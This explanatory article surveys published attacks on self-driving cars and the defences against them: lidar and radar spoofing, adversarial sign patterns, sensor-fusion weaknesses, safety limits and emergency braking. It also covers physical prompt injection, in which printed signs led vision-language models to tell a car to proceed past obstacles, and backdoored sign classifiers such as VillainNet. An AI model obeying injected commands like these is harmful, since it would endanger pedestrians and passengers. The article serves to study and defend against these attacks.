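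Pulse coding is another defence. Hesai's XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, apparently varies the gap between them, and accepts only echoes with the right gap. Random false pulses matched the gap often enough to add only 113 points. Even that can be too many, since thinning a false car to 100 points reduced the attack's success by only 3 percent on average. A longer code would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules cap the laser's total power. Dividing that power among *N* pulses cuts the lidar's range to roughly 1/√*N* of the original, so four pulses would halve it.

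### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Hiding an object requires less precision than creating one. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker sends a rapid stream of false pulses that reaches the lidar during every measurement and scatters the object's points to random distances. The attacker does not need to predict the lidar's timing, so varying that timing offers much less protection. In an outdoor test, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues hid five real cars from an Apollo detector for more than ten seconds.

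They also simulated Apollo approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 to 20 metres away, Apollo crashed in every run without the XT32's coded pulses, including those that used the effects measured on the randomly timed Helios. With the coded pulses it never crashed, although the attack could still hide a car from the detector in up to 32 percent of cases. Apollo's tracker probably kept track of the car when the detector missed it, as it did with the stop signs.

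Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025). Roadside equipment targeted the lidar on an approaching, human-driven car from up to 110 metres away. The lidar was a Livox Horizon, which has random timing. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from the lidar's detection software at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

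The team also developed an attack on coded pulses. A lidar has to tolerate small errors in the gap between pulses, so a faster stream of false pulses is more likely to match the code. Firing faster overheats and weakens the attacker's laser, so the new attack fires only while the lidar scans the target. In stationary tests on two coded lidars, it removed at least 96 percent of the points in the target area, while the older attack removed at most about 20 percent.

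On the road, the results with one of these lidars, Hesai's AT128, were less clear:

| Distance to pedestrian | Detected without an attack | Attack success at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 49% | 50% |

Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack's 50 percent success rate at that range is not evidence that it worked. The attack's effect is clear at longer distances.

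The researchers let driving software control a vehicle only at low speed. The vehicle ran an older version of Autoware and normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made it brake to a stop from 15 km/h and stay stopped until the attack ended. This vehicle detected obstacles with a single older lidar, so the crash is weak evidence about robotaxis that also use cameras and radar. Waymo's own lidars were not on sale, so neither study could test them.

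Removal attacks leave randomly scattered points, a pattern that rarely occurs in normal driving. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that software could look for this pattern and slow the car down when it appears. Recovering the hidden objects is harder because the scattered points no longer show the objects' shapes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform, a record of the received light over time.

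The new lidar chip gives each shot random properties that an attacker cannot predict, and is designed to reject false pulses and use only echoes of its own laser. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which studies attacks on lidar localization, also recommends randomized pulses, but warns that relay attacks may be possible without predicting them. A relay sends the lidar's own pulse back, so the false echo cannot make an object appear closer than the attacker's equipment.

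### False and hidden radar targets

An attacker can create a false radar target by transmitting a copy of the radar's chirp with a chosen delay or change in frequency. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration in which Miura and colleagues falsified the distance measured by a radar of this type. Strong noise at the radar's frequencies can also hide real echoes. Varying the chirps unpredictably should make precise false targets harder to create, much as random timing does for lidar, but it would not stop noise from hiding an object.

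An attacker can sometimes hide a car from radar without using a transmitter. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues used two small, specially designed objects to continuously hide a car from a real test vehicle's perception system, which combined radar, lidar and cameras.

### Light and interference in cameras

Bright light can blind a camera or distort the distances calculated from its images. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes DoubleStar, an earlier attack that shines two strong lights at a pair of cameras so that the software matches the wrong points in the two images. In the earlier example, a false match that increased the shift between the images from 10 pixels to 15 would make an object 30 metres away appear to be 20 metres away.

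Lasers can also disrupt object detection. Earlier versions of this attack needed constant adjustment, but Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the beam* (2026) describes a fixed laser that needs none, as well as a real-time defence. Tesla's cars display an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, but a pattern of light that leaves most of the image intact might not trigger such a warning.

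Electromagnetic interference can bypass a camera's lens. Xiao and colleagues report that attackers have injected signals into sensor circuits and communication cables, so a camera with a clear view could still deliver a corrupted image. A checksum would detect changes made after the camera calculated it, but not earlier changes to the electrical signal.

Thermal cameras, which detect people and animals by their heat, have different weaknesses. heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* describes three that University of Florida researchers presented at NDSS in 2026. They involve image distortion, calibration and the lens. Both ordinary heat sources and deliberately placed ones can trigger them, so protecting against attacks would also make the cameras more reliable in normal use.

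### Tape, scratches and mirrors

An attacker who can touch the car may not need any electronics. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that researchers from Munich presented an attack at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026 that uses a particular kind of tape over a lidar or camera. They call it a perspective-shift attack, which suggests that the tape changes where objects appear to be instead of hiding them. If so, a blockage test might not detect it, because plenty of light would still get through. A fleet operator that inspects its sensors every day could find the tape easily, but a private owner might not look.

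*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes a similar attack in which a small scratch on a camera's front glass changes the estimated distance to objects. The attacker needs access only once because the scratch remains. Software that searches the road for suspicious objects would not find the cause, since it is on the lens.

An attacker can use mirrors to cause false lidar readings without touching the car. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used cheap mirrors to redirect a lidar's laser beams. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror sheet on the road. It left a gap in the point cloud like the shadow behind a solid object, and the detector reported a car there. Kobayashi's team tested the attack at distances from 1 to 14 metres and developed a check called BB-Validator that stopped it every time.

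### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion can defeat many of these attacks because a laser aimed at a lidar does not normally create the same object in a radar or camera. Suppose a car accepts an object only if at least two of its three types of sensor detect it:

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False car in the lidar | No | Yes | No | No object (correct) |
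| Real car hidden from the lidar | Yes | No | Yes | Object (correct) |
| Same, but too dark for the camera | No | No | Yes | No object (wrong) |
| False car in the camera and lidar | Yes | Yes | No | Object (wrong) |

This protection disappears if one sensor dominates. If the lidar's reading has a weight of 0.6, the others have 0.2 each, and the car accepts any total above 0.5, the lidar alone determines every result. It makes sense to give the lidar more weight in ordinary driving because it measures position accurately. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make the same point about fusion in general, that a false reading affects the car's behaviour only if it outweighs the true ones.

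The car could instead react to anything that any sensor detects. An attacker would then have to fool every sensor to hide an object, but could stop the car by fooling just one.

*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on cameras alone had little effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor, and identified lidar as the critical sensor. It proposes a monitor that uses probabilities to assess disagreements between sensors. Adding more lidars may help less than expected. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain that lidars scanning the same area interfere with each other, so probably only one covers each area.

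### Attacks on fusion itself

Before two sensors can confirm an object, the software must check that both detected the same one. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before detection, from late fusion, which combines separate detections. In late fusion, the software can project the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and accept a match if the projected box overlaps the camera's box enough.

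The overlap test checks direction much better than distance. Suppose a real car is 30 metres away and false lidar points make it appear 33 metres away along the same line of sight. Seen from behind, its lidar box shrinks to (30/33)², or about 83 percent, of its former area and still fits inside the camera's box. A test that required 50 percent overlap would accept it.

Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this weakness in what they called a frustum attack. The attack can shift a car's apparent position by several metres, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Stereo cameras could provide an independent distance measurement, but Hallyburton told the magazine that nobody had software validated well enough to decide whether the two sensors agreed, or what the car should do if they did not.

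Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception from 2019 to 2025 and found that few examined fusion. They also designed an attack that uses infrared light to put a false object in the camera image and laser pulses to put one at the same place in the point cloud. In a digital simulation, the combined system accepted the false object with high confidence. This shows that fusion can accept two false readings that agree, but not that an attacker could keep them aligned on a moving car. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is stronger evidence that fusion can fail in practice, because their two objects misled all three types of sensor on a real vehicle.

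## Signs and objects: printed patterns, written commands and poisoned models

An attacker can make a car misread a sign by sticking a printed pattern on it, without interfering with any sensor. The camera records the altered sign accurately, but the recognition model may still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### How a correct calculation gives a wrong answer

A recognition model calculates a score for each kind of object it has learned and converts each score into a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. The confidence reflects how closely the image matches patterns from the training images. It can be badly wrong for an image unlike any the model was trained on.

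A simple model shows how this happens. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score *s*. The confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 3 means 95 percent confidence that the image shows a stop sign. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but together they lower it by 6, from 3 to −3, and the confidence falls to 5 percent.

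Random noise of the same strength would raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, so it would typically change the total by only about 0.06. A model can therefore work well on a grainy image but fail on a pattern that someone has calculated.

Real models are more complicated, and a pattern on a road sign has to keep working as the car approaches. Attackers therefore calculate the pattern for many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and the result is usually easy to see. They rarely have the carmaker's own model, but they can calculate the pattern on a public model and hope it fools the car's model too. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

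Checks for internal faults find nothing wrong, as with the false distance in the braking example. An attacker may aim to hide a real sign or create a false one, and researchers have also tried patterns on road surfaces and the backs of vehicles.

### Published attacks on four production cars

Nearly all the early research tested these patterns on public models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested them on four production cars. They chose three published attacks for hiding signs, RP2, SIB and FTE, which had all worked as transfer attacks in earlier experiments. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them and ran each attack on two public models, producing six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign.

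The four cars were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which four they used and called them C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both. This made five recognition functions across the four cars, and six patterns for each function gave 30 combinations.

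The team drove each car towards the signs three times per combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, against an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers. But two of the six stop-sign patterns hid the sign from C2 in all three runs. One was an RP2 pattern, although RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate (18.9 percent). FTE had the highest (89.8 percent), and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars here. Success on public models was therefore a poor predictor of success on these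 cars.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate seems generous because it counts every car sold by all five possible brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The tests measured only what the display showed, not whether a car braked or changed speed.

### Cars that remember signs

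Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars resisted the attacks partly because their software keeps detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove C2, C3 and C4 past the place where the sign had been, the cars behaved as if it were still there, and dropped it from memory only after passing that place. An ordinary tracker typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

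This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single successful detection is enough for the car to store it. Suppose a car has *k* separate chances to detect a sign, and a pattern fools it with probability *p* each time. If the results are independent, then

- the chance of hiding a real sign is *p^k*, because the pattern must work every time;
- the chance of creating a false sign is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, because the pattern only has to work once.

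A slower car has more chances to store a sign. The tests began about 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 20 chances at that speed and about 4 at 30 mph.

| Chance of fooling the car each time | Number of chances | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 66% | 99.99% |
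| 90% | 20 | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.01% | 34% |
| 10% | 20 | Nearly 0% | 88% |

The slow speed in the car park therefore probably helped the cars, and some of the patterns that failed there might work on a road. Independence is also a strong assumption, as it was in the tracker calculation. If the first result instead determined all the others, a pattern with a 90 percent chance would hide a real sign or create a false one 90 percent of the time. The true figures probably lie between these two extremes.

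The researchers' own version of the formula multiplies the success rates measured at different distances, so a low rate at one distance can greatly reduce a hiding attack's estimated success. On the model used to design it, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but in only 10 percent of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Allowing for memory at normal road speeds reduced its estimated success to 6.6 percent. For SIB, which can also create false signs, the estimated success of transfer attacks was 12.4 percent for hiding a sign and 64.2 percent for creating one.

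However, memory does not fully explain the results on the four cars:

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Patterns that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every pattern without such memory, while the only car that was fooled has it. The recognition models themselves must differ in ways that affect resistance, and the researchers call memory only a potential major factor. Maps cannot explain the failed attacks, because no map would include signs placed temporarily on a car park roof.

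Remembering signs is useful in ordinary driving because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the camera's view of it, and a new speed limit applies only once the car reaches the sign. There is no public evidence that carmakers intended this memory as protection against attacks. It helps against attacks that hide a real sign, but it also preserves a false one. A defence added to such a car would therefore need to defeat a hiding attack only once during the approach, but would have to block a false sign throughout it.

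The effect on a third kind of attack, which makes the car mistake one sign for another, depends on which detection the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to succeed while the car is still far from the sign. If later detections replace earlier ones, the attack has to succeed when the car is close.

### False signs that look like street art

Later work has concentrated on the easier direction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that look like graffiti or advertisements but that a recognition model detects as road signs. Their method, DiffSign, keeps some features of a sign and replaces others, for example by putting a ghost where the word "STOP" should be. It adjusts the picture until a public recognition model detects the chosen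 sign. The picture could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker does not need to touch a real sign.

The method works because people and recognition models rely on different features. The team made versions of a stop sign with one feature removed, then showed them to 100 people and a model:

| Feature removed | People who recognised a stop sign | Images in which the model did |
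|---|---|---|
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |

Few people recognised a stop sign without the text, but the model usually did. Its results worsened more when the sign lost its colour or shape.

DiffSign's pictures also transfer better between models than older patterns do. In digital tests, SIB's false stop sign fooled the model used to design it 98.6 percent of the time, but fooled six of seven other models less than 7 percent of the time. DiffSign averaged 82.7 percent across the same eight models. With printed posters outdoors, it fooled the model in 83.3 percent of video frames overall, though a false stop sign at night did so in only 47.8 percent. A car that keeps detected signs in memory might still accept the false one at night, because one detection is enough.

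Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past their posters, ten times in each scenario. In 97 percent of the passes, the cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning that did not exist. The team moved each car away between runs so that its memory of one success could not carry over to the next. These results are much stronger evidence of a weakness in production cars than tests on public models. But an observer in the back seat judged the result from the display, as in the earlier study, and the researchers did not report that either car braked.

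The effect on driving was tested only in simulation, where the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for any of three older kinds of false sign, including SIB's. The model recognised SIB's sign only from close range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection of a false sign is therefore enough only if it comes in time for the car to act on it.

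Filtering out such pictures is difficult because they look much like ordinary objects. One filter, NutNet, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44 percent but also cut detection of real signs to 4 percent. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97 percent of real detections but left DiffSign's success rate at 83 percent. A detector that checks whether an image's meaning is consistent with the model's answer caught the pictures without text but missed some with text.

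Ma and colleagues suggest that models should give more weight to text. An attacker would then have to include readable words, which people would be more likely to notice. But a model that understands text creates another opportunity for attackers.

### Written commands

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can read a sign that no traffic authority has used. This could help a car understand a handwritten notice at roadworks, but it could also lead the car to follow instructions on a sign that anyone could print. Planting such a sign is a physical form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in the material that a language model processes.

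*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such commands on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. In one scene, the car is waiting while pedestrians cross in front of it. A sign reading "Proceed" did not change the model's answer, but the same word in slightly different colours changed the answer to an instruction to go.

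CHAI uses another language model to suggest short phrases, then tries different combinations of phrases and colours. It searches for one sign that works across many images, because an attacker cannot know exactly what the car's camera will record. The wording matters most, though design also helps. When the aim was to make the car proceed, plain black-and-white versions of the phrases worked 66 percent of the time with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the fully optimised signs worked 84 percent of the time.

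Across all the target actions, CHAI succeeded 81.8 percent of the time with GPT-4o on the images used to design the signs. The results on new images were similar, but they also show why the choice of model matters:

| Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, often gave the attacker's chosen answer without any attack, so the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The researchers added the signs digitally to recorded images and measured only the models' answers, so the results don't show how a car would drive.

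A further experiment used a small robot car and printed signs. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. With a sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.8 percent of the photographs from the car's camera, compared with 4.3 percent without a sign. With a sign beside the route, the rate was 92.5 percent. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe. A better object detector would not have helped there, because the model had already recognised the danger.

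Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in DriveLM. An attacker could therefore choose a language that few people nearby can read.

Ignoring all text would stop the attack but also prevent the car from reading legitimate signs. A digital signature would not solve the problem either, because a car must sometimes obey strangers, such as a road worker with a handheld sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to determine whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances. One way to do that would be a separate check that stops the car from driving into pedestrians, whatever the model outputs.

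#### Language models in production cars

Production systems now use vision-language models too, but probably not in the way DriveLM does. In Waymo's design, the vision-language model works alongside a faster part that fuses sensor data, and a separate layer checks the planned path. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*, a second-hand account, reports that Waymo's language model builds on Google's Gemini and that the faster part handles 99 percent of ordinary driving. A written command would therefore have less direct control over a Waymo car than over DriveLM, where the language model's answer is the driving decision.

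According to HackerNoon, Tesla says the outputs of its end-to-end model can include decisions written in plain language. That ability does not show that the model would act on words written on a sign. There seems to be no published test of CHAI or a similar attack on either company's cars.

### Poisoned models

The attacks described so far exploit accidental weaknesses in a model, but an attacker with access to the training process can plant a backdoor that responds to a chosen trigger.

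*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated model poisoning with traffic signs. The researchers added a mark about the size of a Post-it note to some of the training images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed-limit signs. The trained model still recognised ordinary stop signs but classified marked ones as speed-limit signs. Some of its neurons were active only when the mark was present.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure accuracy on normal images. A model could classify all 10,000 signs in a test set correctly and still misread a sign with the trigger if no sign in the set had it. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) contrasts backdoors with cruder poisoning that makes a model worse in general, which developers would probably notice before release. It found no reports of poisoning incidents in the media or earlier research, although a backdoor that nobody has triggered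 could easily go unnoticed.

#### VillainNet

In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) made a backdoor harder to find by hiding it in one part of a supernet. A supernet is a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share weights. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving carefully through a storm and a faster one in clear weather. Some supernets contain as many as 10^19 subnetworks.

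Because the subnetworks share weights, ordinary poisoning spreads to all of them. When the researchers poisoned a supernet in the usual way, the backdoor was detectable in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled. VillainNet adds a second goal to the training. The target subnetwork learns the attacker's answer to images with the trigger, while the others learn the correct one. The training penalises mistakes more heavily in subnetworks that differ more from the target, which confines the backdoor to the target and similar subnetworks.

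On a set of German traffic signs, the trigger worked in 75 to 99.6 percent of cases when the target subnetwork was active. The target subnetworks classified 94 to 96 percent of normal images correctly, close to the original 96 percent. A tester choosing subnetworks at random would need to examine 66 on average to find one with a detectable backdoor, or 250 for the best-hidden version.

Those averages understate the work needed for a reliable test. In the best-hidden case, the backdoor was detectable in 4 of 1,000 subnetworks, so the chance of missing it after *n* random tests is 0.996ⁿ. That chance is 37 percent after 250 tests and 5 percent after about 750. The calculation assumes that testing the right subnetwork would reveal the backdoor, but the researchers measured detectability with their own trigger, which a real tester would not know.

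A carmaker, however, knows which subnetworks its cars use. If a car switches among only ten, the carmaker can test all ten instead of sampling from 10^19, and a backdoor in any other subnetwork would never become active. This removes most of the extra protection that the supernet gives the attacker, although it does not reveal the trigger.

The attacker also needs access to the training process or the supply chain, and has to know how the car chooses its subnetworks. Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers work, said in a news release that VillainNet could let attackers take control of a vehicle and hold its passengers hostage. The experiments do not support that claim, because they tested image classifiers in a laboratory, and making a car misread a sign is very different from controlling it. It is also unclear whether any production car uses a supernet.

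#### Triggers without a visible mark

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor for end-to-end driving models that responds to the movements of one or more nearby vehicles. An attacker could activate it by driving in a particular way. Inspecting signs or searching images for suspicious patterns would not reveal this trigger, because each image would show only ordinary vehicles on a road.

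## Last checks before the car moves: command limits, emergency braking and safe stops

Late checks can still block or override a command before it reaches the brakes, throttle or steering, even if a poisoned model or a false sign has led to a wrong decision. Most of them test only the result, such as whether a command is too strong or a collision is too close, and not how the driving stack reached its decision. If these checks are not enough, the car can make a safe stop, but an attacker may be trying to cause that stop.

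### Limits on commands

The driver-assistance software openpilot sends its commands through a CAN adapter called the panda, which runs its own firmware. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda lets control messages onto the CAN bus only while cruise control is on, and pressing the brake pedal must always cut them off at once. The firmware also limits the strength of each command, allowing acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared and braking of up to 3.5.

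These limits work well against faults that produce extreme values. If a flipped bit turned a request for 2 metres per second squared into 32, the panda would block the command.

Command limits don't block a wrong command of ordinary size. In the earlier stop-line example, a false distance reduced the braking from 3.0 to 1.3 metres per second squared. Both values are within the limits, and so is no braking at all. Small errors can also add up, since five seconds of the maximum permitted acceleration adds 22 mph to a car's speed.

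*Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, says that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, so openpilot also limits steering. At this limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it could still cross the line in less than a second. Researchers often assume that an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. The limit therefore does not keep the car in its lane, though it gives a very alert driver a chance to correct the car.

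Tighter limits would block more attacks but also more legitimate manoeuvres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, and about 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road. openpilot has to leave such hard braking to the driver or to the car's own emergency system.

### A minimum following distance

A fixed limit takes no account of traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, does. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

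*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *ρ* to react, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car can brake at up to *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

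Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 metres, or about 65, and the front car covers 25, so the minimum gap is about 40 metres. If the real gap is shorter, the rear car has to brake.

A separate program can apply this rule to any planner, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. If a backdoor made the planner follow too closely, the program would detect this as long as it had accurate measurements of the gap and the speeds.

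The rule fails when its measurements are false. Suppose the real gap is 30 metres but the sensors report 45. The reported gap satisfies the rule, although the car is 10 metres too close. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can and the rear car reacts as in the worst case, they collide at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph. Similarly, if the sensors report the front car's speed as 25 metres per second instead of 20, the calculated minimum gap falls to 26 metres and the real gap of 30 metres seems sufficient. An attacker can also make the gap look too short, so that the car brakes unnecessarily.

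### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking intervenes later, when a collision is only seconds away. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a version based on published guidelines and regulations. It divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It first warns the driver when this time is shorter than the driver would need to react and stop. If the car's own speed is *v* metres per second, it then applies 90 percent braking when the time to collision falls below *v*/3.8 seconds, 95 percent below *v*/5.8 and full braking below *v*/9.8.

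Consider a car travelling at 15 metres per second behind another at 10. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, and the three thresholds are 3.9, 2.6 and 1.5 seconds. In one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues simulated, the measured gap was 38 metres too long whenever the real gap was under 20 metres. If neither car changes speed, the calculation gives these results:

| Real gap | Real time to collision | Correct response | Reported gap | Calculated time | Actual response |
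|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 m | 3.8 s | 90% braking | 57 m | 11.4 s | None |
| 12 m | 2.4 s | 95% braking | 50 m | 10.0 s | None |
| 5 m | 1.0 s | Full braking | 43 m | 8.6 s | None |

The driver gets no warning either. If the driver can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the warning sounds when the calculated time falls to 5 seconds, which it never does.

The result therefore depends on where the emergency braking system gets its distance measurement. Some cars use the same neural network as the driver-assistance software, while others use a separate sensor. Some cars switch emergency braking off when driver assistance is on.

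### openpilot under attack

Chen and colleagues compared these protections by connecting openpilot 0.9.7 to a driving simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios. In some, the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or suddenly braked to a stop. In the others, a vehicle cut in or moved out of the lane. They ran each scenario ten times for each combination of two starting distances and three kinds of attack, for a total of 360 runs, or 120 for each kind of attack.

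The researchers injected errors into the output of openpilot's neural network instead of showing the car adversarial patterns. The errors were ones that such patterns had caused in earlier research. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. Another changed the predicted curvature of the lane by 3 percent, enough to alter the steering by up to 10 degrees. A mixed attack did both. The experiment therefore measured how well the protections work once an attack has corrupted the model's output, not how often an attack would do so.

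Without any protection, every run ended in an accident. The researchers then tested several combinations of emergency braking, command limits like the panda's and a simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react. The table gives the share of accidents each one prevented:

| Protection | False distance | False curvature | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
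| Braking on corrupted data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| Braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, limits and braking on corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

In the simulated false-distance attack, emergency braking prevented every accident when it used an independent sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the corrupted distance. This is strong evidence for giving emergency braking a separate source of data, though the simulation assumed that the separate sensor was always right. An attack on both sensors, like those on sensor fusion, would remove the advantage.

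False curvature was harder to counter because the car can leave its lane in a moment. No combination prevented much more than half of these accidents. Emergency braking helped partly by luck, because the car often accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, triggering the brakes and stopping before it left the lane.

In the mixed attack, a driver alone prevented 69.17 percent of accidents, but a driver with command limits and emergency braking prevented only about 50 percent. Chen and colleagues blame emergency braking, which had priority over the driver and could interrupt a steering correction. That could be part of the explanation, but a driver with command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38.33 percent, so adding braking to that combination improved the result. The fall from 69.17 percent came with the command limits, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. Each figure comes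 from 120 runs, so a gap of 31 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

The researchers never tested command limits alone. In the other two attacks, adding them to the driver changed the result by only a few points, up in one and down in the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of the limits.

Drivers who reacted faster prevented more accidents, especially those caused by false curvature. A driver acting alone prevented 77.5 percent of these with a reaction time of one second, compared with 40 percent at 3.5 seconds. Ice made accidents harder to prevent, and with tyre grip reduced by three quarters, the combination of driver, command limits and emergency braking that relied on corrupted data prevented only 18.33 percent of the false-curvature accidents.

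Chen and colleagues also tried a neural network that took over the controls when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. Even with correct sensor data, it prevented only 23 to 40 percent of accidents. In the false-distance attack, it avoided nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead but often steered out of the lane instead.

openpilot also had accidents without an attack, in 12 of 120 runs. Ten of them happened when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop, so some of the accidents in the attack runs might have happened anyway. The simulated driver followed fixed rules, and a real one might be distracted or might notice that something was wrong much earlier. None of the results with a driver apply to a robotaxi.

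### Making a cautious car stop

A needless stop can block a road or cause a collision from behind, and a cautious car makes one easier to provoke.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, presented at NDSS in 2022, Wan, Shen and colleagues searched for harmless objects that make planning software stop a car needlessly. Their tool, PlanFuzz, starts with a rule the planner should follow, such as to keep going if the lane is clear. It then places ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, where they do not block the car. It moves them around, keeping the changes that bring the planner closer to a decision to stop, until the planner breaks the rule.

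PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. In some cases, objects beside an empty road made the car stop permanently. In another, the car gave up a necessary lane change. These planners are open-source, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would react to the same objects.

This attack uses real boxes, which the sensors measure correctly. The planner therefore receives accurate data, and redundancy, sensor fusion and authentication have no false data to detect. The fault lies in the planner's safety margins. Narrower margins would let the car pass the boxes, but might also make it pass too close to a cyclist who is about to pull out.

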